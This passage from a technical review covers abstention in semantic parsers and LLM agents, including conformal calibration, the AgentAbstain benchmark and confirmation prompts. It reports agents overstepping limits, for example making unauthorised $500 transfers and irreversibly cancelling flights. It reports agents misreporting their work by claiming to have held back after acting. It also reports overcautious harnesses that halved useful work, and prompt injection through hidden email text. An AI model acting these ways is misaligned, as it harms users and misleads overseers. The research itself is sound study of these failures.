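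They tested the method on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. They replaced single words with pairs of adjacent words, because "largest" needs a different command in "largest river" than in "largest city". The system recovered the parts of the command with 70% recall. In 84% of those cases, only one way of assembling the parts matched the training data, which gave 59% recall on full commands. Precision was 100%.

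The best conventional parser of the time got 91.1% of GeoQuery right. Khani and colleagues suggest certifying 59% of commands through unanimity and leaving the others to a conventional parser or a person. They acknowledge that real questions do not satisfy their assumptions, so the perfect precision is a test result and the proof does not guarantee it. With no mistakes in about 165 commands, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.8%, at 95% confidence.

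### A unanimous but wrong command

If "seat" never appears in the training examples, the mappings in C can assign it any meaning. They therefore assign different meanings to "Change my seat to 23A", and the system correctly abstains. It also abstains on "Scrap my San Francisco trip" if "scrap" is missing from the examples, even though the airline supports that request.

The result is different if the examples use "seat" for something else. Travellers often say "seat" when they mean a place on a flight, so an airline's training data might include:

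| Request | Command |
|---|---|
| Book my flight | `buyTicket` |
| Book my seat | `buyTicket` |
| Change my flight | `switchFlight` |

The words then satisfy

change my seat = change my flight − book my flight + book my seat,

and the commands give `switchFlight` − `buyTicket` + `buyTicket` = `switchFlight`. Every mapping that fits the examples agrees, so the system changes the flight. Pairs of adjacent words satisfy the same sum, so using them would not help. The unfamiliar "23A" would make the system abstain on the full request, but "Change my seat" would go through.

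The proof fails here because the true mapping is not in the family. The oracle that Ferguson and colleagues use to define competence returns `buyTicket` for "Book my seat" and nothing for "Change my seat". No mapping that adds up the contributions of separate words can produce both outputs and handle the flight examples correctly. A developer could add "Change my seat" to the training data with an empty command, but the new example would contradict the other three. Khani and colleagues removed contradictory examples from GeoQuery as noise, and the same procedure might remove this one.

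A broader family of mappings could include the oracle, but it would also include more mappings that fit the training data and assign different commands to other sentences. In the extreme case, where any sentence can have any command, the system can safely execute commands only for the training sentences.

Agreement among several samples from one language model is a much weaker test than the unanimity principle, which requires every mapping in the family that fits the data to agree.

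### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal methods do not certify individual commands. They limit how often a system goes wrong on average, and they work with any parser and any confidence score. The version for abstention, called conformal risk control, works as follows:

1. The developer collects n requests that the parser has not trained on, runs the parser on them, and records the confidence of each command and whether it was right.
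2. The developer chooses a tolerable error rate α, such as 10%.
3. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the wrong commands that score at or above it. Call this number k.
4. The system uses the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, and abstains whenever a command scores below it.

With 254 calibration requests and α at 10%, the threshold can let through at most 24 wrong commands. The formula adds 1 in case the system gets the next request wrong.

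The probability that the system acts on a new request and gets it wrong is guaranteed to be at most α. This guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the new request and the calibration requests could swap places without changing the probabilities. Calibration requests sampled at random from the same traffic as the new request meet this condition. Requests from another airline, or from before the airline added an action, may not.

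This guarantee limits the average error rate over all requests, with refusals treated as harmless. A system that acts on half its requests could therefore meet a 10% limit even if 20% of its executed commands were wrong. Other conformal procedures directly limit selective risk, the error rate among executed commands, but they refuse more requests.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum share of requests a system must refuse to keep its selective risk, the error rate among the commands it executes, within a limit α. If the parser gets a share μ of requests wrong, the minimum is (μ − α)/(1 − α). When μ is 24% and α is 10%, the minimum is 15.6%. Refusing 15.6 wrong commands out of 100 leaves 84.4, of which 8.4 are wrong, or about 10%. With μ at 42%, the minimum rises to 35.6%. These figures assume a score that ranks every wrong command below every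 correct one, so a system using an ordinary confidence score will have to refuse more requests.

### A guarantee for choosing tables and columns

Many text-to-SQL systems choose the relevant tables and columns before they write a query, a step called schema linking. In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied conformal methods to this step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to list the tables and columns for each question. Its token probabilities were close to 100% whether the list was right or wrong, so they used its activations to look for mistakes.

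Chen and colleagues' detector looks for branching points, the tokens where the list departs from the correct one. Small classifiers, each reading a different layer of the model, label every token. Each classifier uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α. (Researchers call this probability coverage, but it is not the share of requests on which a system acts.) Chen and colleagues combine five classifiers by a form of majority vote, which weakens the guarantee to 1 − 2α, or 80% when α is 10%. If the combined set includes the label "branching point", the system stops.

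Without abstention, the model chose exactly the right tables for 79.7% of BIRD questions. With the detector, it acted on 68.1% of questions and was right on 98.9% of those. It refused the other 31.9%, though it would have chosen the right tables for about four in ten of them. For columns, it acted on 64.5% of questions and was right on 97.4% of those.

These results are much better than the guarantee requires. However, the guarantee averages over all tokens, few of which are branching points, so it does not strictly limit the share of branching points that the detector misses. In the tests, the share the detector caught was above the theoretical level.

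The guarantee also covers only the choice of tables and columns, not the final query. When a person helped with the doubtful choices, the system selected the right tables for 96.9% of questions and the right columns for 96.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model then wrote a correct query for 64.7% of questions. When given the correct tables and columns for every question, the model was right on 66.2%, so about a third of its queries were wrong for other reasons.

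Chen and colleagues assume that new questions follow the same distribution as the training data, and every question in BIRD has a reference query. An unsupported question has no correct list of tables, so there is no token at which the model departs from one. The detector might still react to unusual activations, but the proof does not cover that case.

### How the labels affect the guarantee

A conformal guarantee also depends on how the developer decides which calibration answers are right. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested this for complete SQL queries. They ran four models specialised in SQL on 508 questions from Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of the Spider benchmark. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system chose the most common result and used its share of the 50 as the confidence score. They randomly split the questions 200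 times, using half for calibration and half for testing, with α at 10%.

Researchers usually mark a query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on the benchmark's database. But two queries with different meanings can return the same result by chance. Liu and colleagues found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries returned the same results on the original databases. Only three of those pairs still matched after the suite was expanded with 24 to 59 extra databases per schema.

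The system seemed to meet the 10% limit when calibrated on the usual labels. Marking the same answers with the suite gave an error rate 2.7 to 10.2 points higher, depending on the model and how the questions were split.

The stricter labels were not reliable either. Two SQL experts judged every distinct answer from two of the models in one run, without knowing how either method had marked it. The figures are the percentage of all test questions on which the system acted and was wrong:

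| Model | Original database | Suite | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9 | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8 | 20.3 | 17.2 |

The suite's figure was lower than the experts' for one model and higher for the other. The experts judged that more than 60% of the answers the suite rejected were not wrong, and that at least 15% of those it accepted were wrong. Some of the reference queries were faulty. One searched for a student called "timmothy ward" in lower case, although the database stored the name with capitals. The query found nothing, so a model that returned the student's phone number got no credit. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query.

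With the usual labels, the system refused between 2% and 28% of questions, depending on the model and the confidence score. Using the suite for both the labels and the confidence scores raised the refusal rate by about 14 to 18 percentage points for three of the four models. It also reduced the errors found by the experts, but they still found errors on more than 10% of all questions for both models.

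This is consistent with the theorem, which limits errors as the calibration labels define them. The study covers one family of benchmarks and models from two related lines, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. The problem could be worse for an airline that counts a command as correct whenever the booking software runs it and nobody complains. A seat request that became an unnoticed flight change would then count as a success, and the most dangerous misparses would be used in calibration as evidence that the system is safe.

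### Rare requests and changing traffic

Even with perfect labels, a limit on average errors can hide a group of requests on which the system always fails, just as good average calibration can. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows this for tool calls that an attacker may have altered, for instance by hiding text in an email that redirects a payment. If one type of argument makes up a share p of all arguments, an overall limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/p for that type. Arguments that set the target of an action, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of the paper's data, so a 1% overall limit could allow errors in about 8% of targets.

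A guarantee can limit the overall error rate and still allow a system to misparse every unsupported request. If 5% of an airline's requests are seat changes, which its system does not support, the system can misparse all of them and still meet a 5% limit, provided it makes no other mistakes. If seat changes then become more common, the error rate will exceed 5%, and the guarantee will no longer apply because the new traffic does not resemble the calibration data.

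Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold and limit for each type of argument. The smallest limit they can certify for a type with n calibration examples is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples. Their data never had more than 22 calibration examples of login credentials, far too few for a 1% limit.

A developer could similarly collect a sample of unsupported requests and set the threshold so that at most 5% get through. That limit would hold however common unsupported requests became, but only for requests like those in the sample. If the parser gave high confidence to unsupported requests such as seat changes, the threshold would have to be so high that it also stopped many supported requests.

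In 16 tests, Kotte applied a threshold from one dataset to another where the model's error rate was above the target. The system's error rate exceeded the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold after each labelled result helped when conditions changed gradually, but did not bring the error rate down to the target in those 14.

### What each guarantee costs

The refusal rates below come from different questions and parsers, so they do not rank the methods.

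| Method | What the guarantee covers | Main assumptions | Requests refused in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRECISE | Every query is a valid reading of the question | The lexicon and the grammatical analysis are correct | 3% to 22.5% |
| Unanimity | Every command is the one the true mapping gives | The family includes the true mapping, and the training examples are correct | 41% on GeoQuery |
| Conformal abstention on whole queries | The system acts wrongly on at most a share α of all requests, on average | New requests resemble the calibration requests, and the labels are correct | 2% to 28% with α at 10% |
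| Conformal schema linking | The detector's set contains the right label for a token with probability at least 1 − 2α | As for whole queries | 32% for tables on BIRD with α at 10% |

PRECISE and the unanimity principle can reject an unsupported request without having seen a similar one, as long as some part of the request does not fit. Conformal abstention has to rely on the confidence score, which may be high even for an unsupported request such as a seat change.

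The assumptions also differ in how easily a developer can check them. With five actions, someone at the airline can read the whole lexicon and remove "seat" as a synonym for "flight". The system would then reject "Book my seat", which it could have handled, but it would no longer mistake "Change my seat" for a request to change a flight. A conformal threshold, by contrast, needs a regular supply of newly labelled requests, because nobody can inspect next month's requests in advance.

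## Whether language-model agents decline what they cannot do

The five-action airline parser makes one decision per request, so it can abstain before it acts. An agent may need a dozen tool calls for a single request, and only the tenth may show that it cannot finish. By then it may have made changes it cannot undo.

*AgentAbstain* gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to "cancel the outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure". A careful agent would look for the window seat before cancelling anything. Leading models instead cancelled the flight and then found no suitable replacement. They accurately told the traveller that the rebooking had failed, but by then the traveller had no flight.

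An agent can abstain before it starts by comparing the request with its tools, as a parser would, or it can stop later if a result shows that continuing would be a mistake. Stopping later helps much less once the agent has taken an irreversible step.

### Scoring tasks in pairs

*AgentAbstain*, published in July 2026, tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline the other, and the two differ in a single detail of the instruction, the data or the tools. The agent works in one or more of 42 simulated environments, such as a flight-booking service or a filing system. Language models wrote the tasks and built the environments. Three people each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed.

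In about half the pairs, the user wants the agent to change something, for instance by sending an email. A program checks whether the agent made the change, and GPT-5.4 judges from the final message whether the agent went ahead or declined. On the task it should decline, the agent passes only if it does not make the change and either refuses or asks a question. An agent that stops without saying anything fails, because the user would not know what had happened. In the other pairs, the user wants only information, so the result depends on the final message alone.

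The main score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts fails the second task of every pair, and one that always refuses fails the first, so both score zero. If an agent ignores the details and acts with probability p, it gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. An agent can do better only by telling the two tasks apart.

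The researchers tested 17 models in four harnesses. The table shows three of the models and the average for all 17, in percent:

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are effectively tied for the lead, but Gemini 3.1 Pro more often goes ahead when it should stop, while Claude Opus 4.7 more often fails to do work it should have done. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. Each model attempted each task once, which leaves a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

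Skill at a task did not help a model recognise when to decline it. A model that completed the first task of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the second. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved their paired accuracy by abstaining better, with abstention gains of 13 and 22 points, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting and worse at abstaining.

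Of the tasks that the models should have declined, their final messages declined about the same share whether the user wanted a change (63.0%) or information (62.0%). Ji and colleagues similarly found that coding agents acted almost as often when a mistake would do more damage as when it would do less.

### Which obstacles agents miss

The tasks that an agent should decline fall into eight categories. The accuracy figures below are averages over the 17 models:

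| Obstacle | Example | Where it first shows | Paired accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | The user says a meeting is at 2pm, but the calendar says 3pm | During the task | 28 |
| Contradictory request | A flight out of Paris on the day the user travels to Paris | In the request | 33 |
| Serious consequences | Posting the user's salary where the whole company can read it | In the request | 36 |
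| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving or deleting | In the request | 39 |
| Missing detail | Sending "the patient's record" without saying which patient | In the request | 51 |
| Danger discovered late | Files in a temporary folder carry a "do not delete" label | During the task | 55 |
| Failed tool | A tool that the task depends on always returns an error | During the task | 56 |
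| Missing tool | The user wants a chat message sent, but the agent has only email tools | In the request and tool list | 67 |

The type of obstacle matters more than how late it appears. Four of the five hardest categories are visible in the request itself. Agents did best when a tool was missing or broken, probably because the obstacle itself keeps the agent from going ahead. For example, an agent with no tool for sending chat messages can go wrong only by improvising. But when the user gives a different meeting time from the one in the calendar, the agent can still send the invitation with either time.

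In the three categories where the obstacle appears during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already returned evidence of the obstacle. The agent went ahead anyway, so more investigation would not have prevented most of these failures.

Some of the other failures may be defensible. A person can fly into Paris in the morning and leave that evening, and someone who asks an agent to post their salary may want it posted. The study has no human scores, so it does not show how often sensible people would have made the same choices.

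The missing-tool category most resembles the seat change. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on every missing-tool task whose paired task they had completed. GPT-5.5 abstained on 78% of such tasks, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on slightly less than half.

### Acting first and declining afterwards

Of all the runs that should have ended in abstention, 59.9% did. In another 17.8%, the agent held back but never clearly said so, and in 19.7% it went ahead as if nothing were wrong. In the remaining 2.6% (115 runs), the agent carried out the action or supplied the information and then wrote a message that amounted to a refusal.

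Some of these messages were warnings that came too late. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Less excusably, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing but still made unauthorised transfers of $500. On tasks that asked for a change the agent should have declined to make, these two models acted and then claimed to have held back in about one run in ten. In another case, three models tried to send $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

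A developer who measured abstention by reading only the final messages would count all 115 runs as successes. The program that checked the agents' actions marked 98 of them as failures. The other 17 runs involved requests for information, which the benchmark scores from the final message alone.

### Recognising an obstacle without stopping

These cases suggest that an agent can notice a reason to stop and still not act on it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, a Salesforce study from October 2026, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues measured noticing and acting separately. They altered tasks from two existing benchmarks, one of command-line jobs and one of customer service for an online shop, so that nobody could properly complete them. In one altered task, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed.

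The agent, GPT-5.5, met the study's strict standard if it did all of the following:

- identified the real obstacle
- did not invent a result
- formally abandoned the task itself
- gave the correct reason

On 64 altered command-line tasks, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 (84.4%) but met the full standard in only 26 (40.6%). In the other 28 of those 54, it responded wrongly. Not all of these responses were harmful, since an agent that stopped but gave the wrong reason would also fail.

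The third condition turned out to be necessary. In one test, the harness could write the formal abandonment on the agent's behalf, and it did so in 53 of the 64 tasks. A scorer that checked only for an abandonment would have credited the agent with abandoning 82.8% of the tasks, although the agent had written none of the abandonments. A forced stop may serve the user equally well, but it is not evidence that the model would have stopped on its own.

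Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found a similar gap in how models decide whether to use a tool. They gave six open models tasks that ranged from trivial sums to calculations no model could do unaided. A simple classifier could use a model's activations from before it began to answer to predict whether the model needed a tool, with a ranking score between 0.89 and 0.96. Yet the models often called tools when they did not need them. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

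The researchers then used the classifier to choose the model's opening words, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This reduced tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. Telling the models to use tools sparingly was less selective, because it often suppressed necessary calls too. The experiment shows that a model's output can fail to reflect information in its activations. It concerns unnecessary calls, however, so it does not show that a missing tool can be detected from activations.

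### Rewarding only abstention

Chen and colleagues also tried to close the gap by changing the harness, the instructions and control software around the agent, without changing the model. In each of eight rounds, GPT-5.5 proposed three new versions of the harness, and the search kept the best one. One search rewarded only correct abstention, and a second rewarded correct abstention and completed work equally.

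The first search seemed very successful on the tasks it used. The share of altered tasks that met the strict standard rose from 45.3% to 93.8% on the command line and from 42.2% to 60.9% in the shop. The researchers then tested the shop versions on new tasks:

| Harness | Altered tasks that met the strict standard | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Rewarded for abstention only | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
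| Rewarded for both | 10 of 32 | 19 of 32 |

Rewarding only abstention did not improve abstention on new tasks, and it halved the useful work. The second search preserved the useful work, but its two extra abstentions could easily be due to chance, since the agent attempted each task only once. The researchers did not test whether the larger gains on the command line carried over to new altered tasks.

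Obstacles that appeared late were the hardest in this study, whereas the pattern in *AgentAbstain* was mixed. For instance, an agent might learn that an order belonged to someone else only after opening it. None of the three harnesses in the table handled any of the 11 new shop tasks of this kind, even by a looser standard that accepted a wrong reason.

On the shop tasks, a simple prompt to reconsider corrected 57.9% of the agent's wrong judgements about whether a task was possible and reversed only 2.5% of the right ones. On the command-line tasks, it corrected none of the failures and turned about 13% of the successes into failures, although the researchers measured success differently before and after the prompt. They also gave the prompt after the agent had finished, whereas a real booking system would have to give it before the agent took an action such as cancelling a flight.

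### An in-car assistant with something missing

An assistant may admit a limit on one attempt and invent an answer to the same request on another. CAR-bench, a 2026 benchmark for in-car assistants, measures this by running each task several times. According to *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays the driver, and the assistant has 58 tools and must follow 19 rules. Some tasks are ordinary and some are ambiguous. In a third group, the benchmark removes a tool, parameter or result that the assistant needs, and the assistant should admit that it cannot do what the driver wants. A driver might ask for a route without tolls when the navigation tool no longer has a setting for tolls.

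GPT-5.5 solved 87.7% of all the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 59.9% in all three, and the second figure matters more for a driver.

Wu and colleagues raised that figure with a collection of written guidance, which their system, TRACE, builds in three steps:

1. The assistant attempts many tasks.
2. A second model compares its successes with its failures and writes or revises short guides, such as how to check that a function exists before promising to use it.
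3. At each turn of a new conversation, the assistant chooses the guides that apply.

With these guides, GPT-5.5 solved 94.5% of the tasks in all three attempts. The guides also helped another company's model, GLM-5.2, whose score rose from 62.8% to 84.8%. But the researchers had developed the guides on the same tasks, so these scores are weak evidence of performance on new ones. On the organisers' hidden tasks, TRACE took first place with the newer GPT-5.6-Sol, solving 70% in all three attempts, compared with about 50% for the baseline.

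That 70% covers all three groups of tasks. *Policy as Code* (2026) reports results by group for the system that won another track of the competition, which had 13 entries. The system did best on tasks with something missing, scoring at least 96% on both reported measures. These tasks were public, and software did part of the work by checking the current list of tools and interrupting any step that tried to use a value the car had returned as "unknown". The result is therefore evidence about the whole system more than about the model's judgement.

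### Whether a similar tool remains

These scores are hard to reconcile with *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, in which small models often called a useless tool if its parameters fitted the request. The results may differ because the tools that remained in that study always included one closely related to the right one.

*AgentAbstain* removed the necessary tool and checked that no combination of the remaining tools could replace it, but did not control how closely they resembled it. Email tools look rather like a tool for chat messages, so some tasks may have included a tempting substitute, while others may have left only tools that nobody would confuse with the missing one.

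Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of missing tools in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* They had three leading models attempt tasks from four benchmarks, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. This produced 1,036 tasks that were meant to be impossible. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were. The instructions told each model to judge whether the task was possible before starting and to stop if it was not.

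Even with that instruction, the models often continued. The figures are the percentage of impossible tasks on which each model failed to stop:

| Model | Average of four benchmarks | Airline and shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4 | 99.1 |

For GPT-5.5, this agrees well with *AgentAbstain*. It stopped on about three-quarters of the impossible tasks in both studies.

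Most models did worst on the airline and shop tasks, which come from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark with the fourteen airline tools. Cheng and colleagues suggest that longer chains of steps make a missing tool harder to notice. Another possible explanation is that the remaining tools resembled the missing one, since a customer-service system usually has several tools that act on the same order or booking. The study did not measure this similarity, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

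When the researchers examined 100 cases in which a model failed to stop, they found that in 91 the model had given an answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that some models remembered the answers from training. That would do no harm in a quiz, but it does not help an airline customer who needs a booking cancelled.

Failures fell greatly when one model planned the task and listed what it required before a second model called any tools. With Qwen3.5-122B as the planner and GPT-OSS-120B carrying out the plan, the system failed to stop on only 2.6% of impossible tasks. The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of the second model. However, these figures cover only impossible tasks, and a planner that rejected too many possible ones would achieve the same low rate.

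Removing a tool's parameters, as CAR-bench does, could affect wrong calls in two opposite ways. A navigation tool without a toll setting is almost the right tool, which should make an assistant more likely to call it. But one detail of the request then matches no parameter, and *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* found that this kind of mismatch reduced wrong calls. An assistant that notices a missing toll setting might still call a similar but wrong tool whose parameters fit every detail of the request.

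Similarity is therefore a plausible explanation for the conflicting results, but the tests with sibling tools used only small models, so differences between models could also explain them. A direct test would remove the right tool from an agent's list and vary only whether a close sibling stayed. Until someone runs that test on current models, the airline's developers cannot assume that a model that declines when it has no booking tools will also decline a seat change when it has `switchFlight`.

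The harness can change the results too. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran several benchmarks with one shared harness. On a widely used test of whether models reject irrelevant tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 93.7% to 77.7%, while Qwen3-30B stayed at about 80%. But on the companion test, in which a model should call a tool, Qwen3-30B fell from 81.3% to 37.5%. A model's published score for declining may therefore not apply in a developer's own harness, and its score for calling tools can change independently.

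Most of these results also predate the strongest models of December 2026. The newest model in these studies is GPT-5.6-Sol, and the only score reported for it is its overall score on CAR-bench's hidden tasks.

### Training models to decline

Larger models are not reliably better at declining tasks they cannot do. Cheng and colleagues found that bigger Qwen3.5 models stopped more often on impossible tasks, but Llama 3.1's rate of failing to stop rose by 29.3% from the 70-billion-parameter version to the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger Llama tended to keep trying alternatives or offer partial answers. Reasoning before acting helped two medium-sized Qwen3.5 models by about 15 points each but slightly worsened the largest, which sometimes suggested outside services instead of stopping. The researchers conclude that how a company trains a family of models matters more than the models'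 size.

Training a model specifically to refuse can work very well on cases like those in its training set, as it did for Qwen3-8B in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*. Even when an unsuitable tool had four extra parameters, the trained model called it in only 4.4% of cases. But every test case lacked a suitable tool, so a model that had learned never to call any tool would have scored even better. The researchers do not report whether the trained model still called suitable tools.

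Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. In its simplest form, every step of an attempt gets credit or blame for the final answer, so a model that searches well and then misreads the result learns to avoid both steps. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) instead assigns credit to separate segments of the attempt. It tested this method on 200 questions that the original model had failed in all five attempts without tools. A model trained with credit for whole attempts answered 24% of them incorrectly, compared with 9% for one trained with the new method. For a smaller model, the rate fell from 32% to 14%.

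These models learned to search when they lacked information, which works only if a search tool can find the answer. Searching cannot fulfill a request to change seats, and a model that has learned to call a tool whenever it is unsure might call `switchFlight`. Training for abstention would have to include tasks that no available tool can complete.

A developer might do this without encouraging needless refusals by training a model on both halves of each pair in *AgentAbstain* and rewarding it for completing one and declining the other. *AgentAbstain* proposes this use of its pairs but does not test it. Results from the booking assistant described earlier are somewhat encouraging, because training with and without the right intent on the list improved its handling of both supported and unsupported requests. However, that system only had to choose a label for each request, whereas an agent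 would also have to learn to check for the window seat before it cancels the flight.

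## What to do between detection and execution

The airline's developers can't count on a model to decline the seat change, so the software around it has to handle doubtful requests. It needs to give the traveller a useful reply and stop a wrong command from running, or at least from doing lasting harm.

### Choosing a reply

A system that withholds a command can reply in five main ways:

| Reply | Suitable requests | Example |
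|---|---|---|
| A refusal that names the limit | Unsupported | "I can't change seats, but the airport desk can." |
| A question about one detail | Supported, but ambiguous or incomplete | "Which of your two San Francisco flights should I cancel?" |
| A paraphrase to confirm | Supported, but the command may be wrong | "Move you from the 10am flight to the 8am flight?" |
| A plan made of supported steps | Achievable only by combining actions | "I can cancel this flight and book one from Oakland for $90 more. Shall I?" |
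| A handover to a person | Beyond the system's ability or authority, but not the staff's | "I've sent your seat request and booking number to our staff." |

The choice depends mainly on whether any available command could be right, and a judge can assess this separately. The system should ask if one could be right, and otherwise refuse or hand over. Asking more often is not enough by itself to prevent overstepping. In UnderspecBench, one model asked three times as often in one harness as in another and overstepped just as much.

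A refusal should be specific, because a traveller who reads "I need more information" will try rephrasing the request. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured how often agents that held back explained exactly what was missing or what needed approval. Without instructions about when to pause, two Claude models gave this explanation in about 95% of the cases where they held back, and Llama 3.1 8B did in 49%. They also recommend that a handover tell the person what the agent tried, which condition it could not meet and what remains to be decided. Otherwise the traveller has to explain everything again.

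Breaking a task into steps suits long tasks that people repeat. Users of the household robot built by Karamcheti and colleagues mostly relied on its basic commands and seldom reused the phrases they had taught it. But three users who had to cool objects and put them away, a task of at least 12 actions, eventually gave about one instruction for every five actions. Reusing steps can also cause new mistakes. For example, the steps for washing a spoon include putting it in the sink, which would not work for a table.

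### Confirming a paraphrase

A paraphrase lets people check a command they cannot read in its original form. *Did You Mean...?* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023) tested this idea on the digital assistant's conversations from their calibration study. Their system, DidYouMean, ran a command directly if the parser was confident. Otherwise, a second model turned the command into an English sentence, and the user decided whether it matched the original request. The second model received the command and the previous turn of the conversation but not the request, so it could not copy the user's words.

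The researchers took 100 commands with a confidence below 60%, of which 67 were wrong. Three crowd workers judged each paraphrase, and the majority decided. The results allow a comparison of four policies:

| Policy | Commands run | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Run only commands above a confidence threshold | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Run the command if the user accepts the paraphrase | 68 | 31 | 37 |
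| Parse the accepted paraphrase again and run the result | 68 | 40 | 28 |

The threshold alone prevented 76% of the wrong commands but also rejected about half of the right ones. The last policy produced the study's main result, a 36% improvement in usability over the threshold with 58% fewer wrong commands than running everything. The 36% is the percentage-point increase in coverage, from 32% to 68%, and it includes wrong commands as well as right ones.

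The last policy ran 24 more right commands than the threshold did, and 12 more wrong ones. If a wrong action carries a penalty of w and a refusal a penalty of r, the last policy has a lower total penalty than the threshold only if w is less than 3r, even ignoring the effort of reading paraphrases. For a flight change, where w was 20r in the earlier example, refusing all 100 would have had a lower total penalty than any of these policies. On this evidence, paraphrases suit doubtful commands that do little harm, such as calendar searches.

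Users accepted the paraphrases of 37 of the 67 wrong commands. Two different commands can produce paraphrases that mean the same thing in English, so users could not always see the error. The researchers suggest that parsing the paraphrase again helped because it removed typos and odd phrasing. Offering a choice of paraphrases helped very little. In a separate test, people who chose from a list corrected five wrong commands but also replaced four right ones with wrong ones.

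The airline has an easier task because it has only five actions. Its developers can write a fixed sentence for each one, such as "Move you from the [old time] flight to the [new time] flight", and have ordinary code fill in the times. A traveller who asked for seat 23A would probably notice that this sentence was wrong, but a freely written paraphrase such as "Change your booking to 23A" would hide the mistake.

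### What users need to see

Asking users to confirm an action works only if the prompt gives them enough information to notice an error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that approval prompts show commands but not their effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to the misuse in 31 of the reports.

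*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to provide more information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`, which contains the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the prompt shows where the file's contents came from.

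The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that the user had forbidden. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved (%) | Permitted actions approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the command as well | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
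| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, because only 20 users saw each one. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions, although half the actions they reviewed were forbidden and they had good reason to be suspicious.

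For the seat change, "Confirm booking change?" is an especially bad prompt because it fits both what the traveller wants and what the system is about to do. A more realistic prompt would quote the traveller's request, state that the command will move them from the 10am flight to the 8am flight, and leave them to compare the two. It would be better to also warn them that they won't get seat 23A, which they asked for, but software that could reliably write that warning would already have found the misparse.

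### Approval fatigue

In ordinary use, people see many prompts, few of which concern a dangerous command. They can start approving prompts out of habit without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. The best-known figure, from Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A newer figure, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is 97%.

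Neither figure proves that users are careless. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a user who read every prompt would also approve 97%. The August article adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

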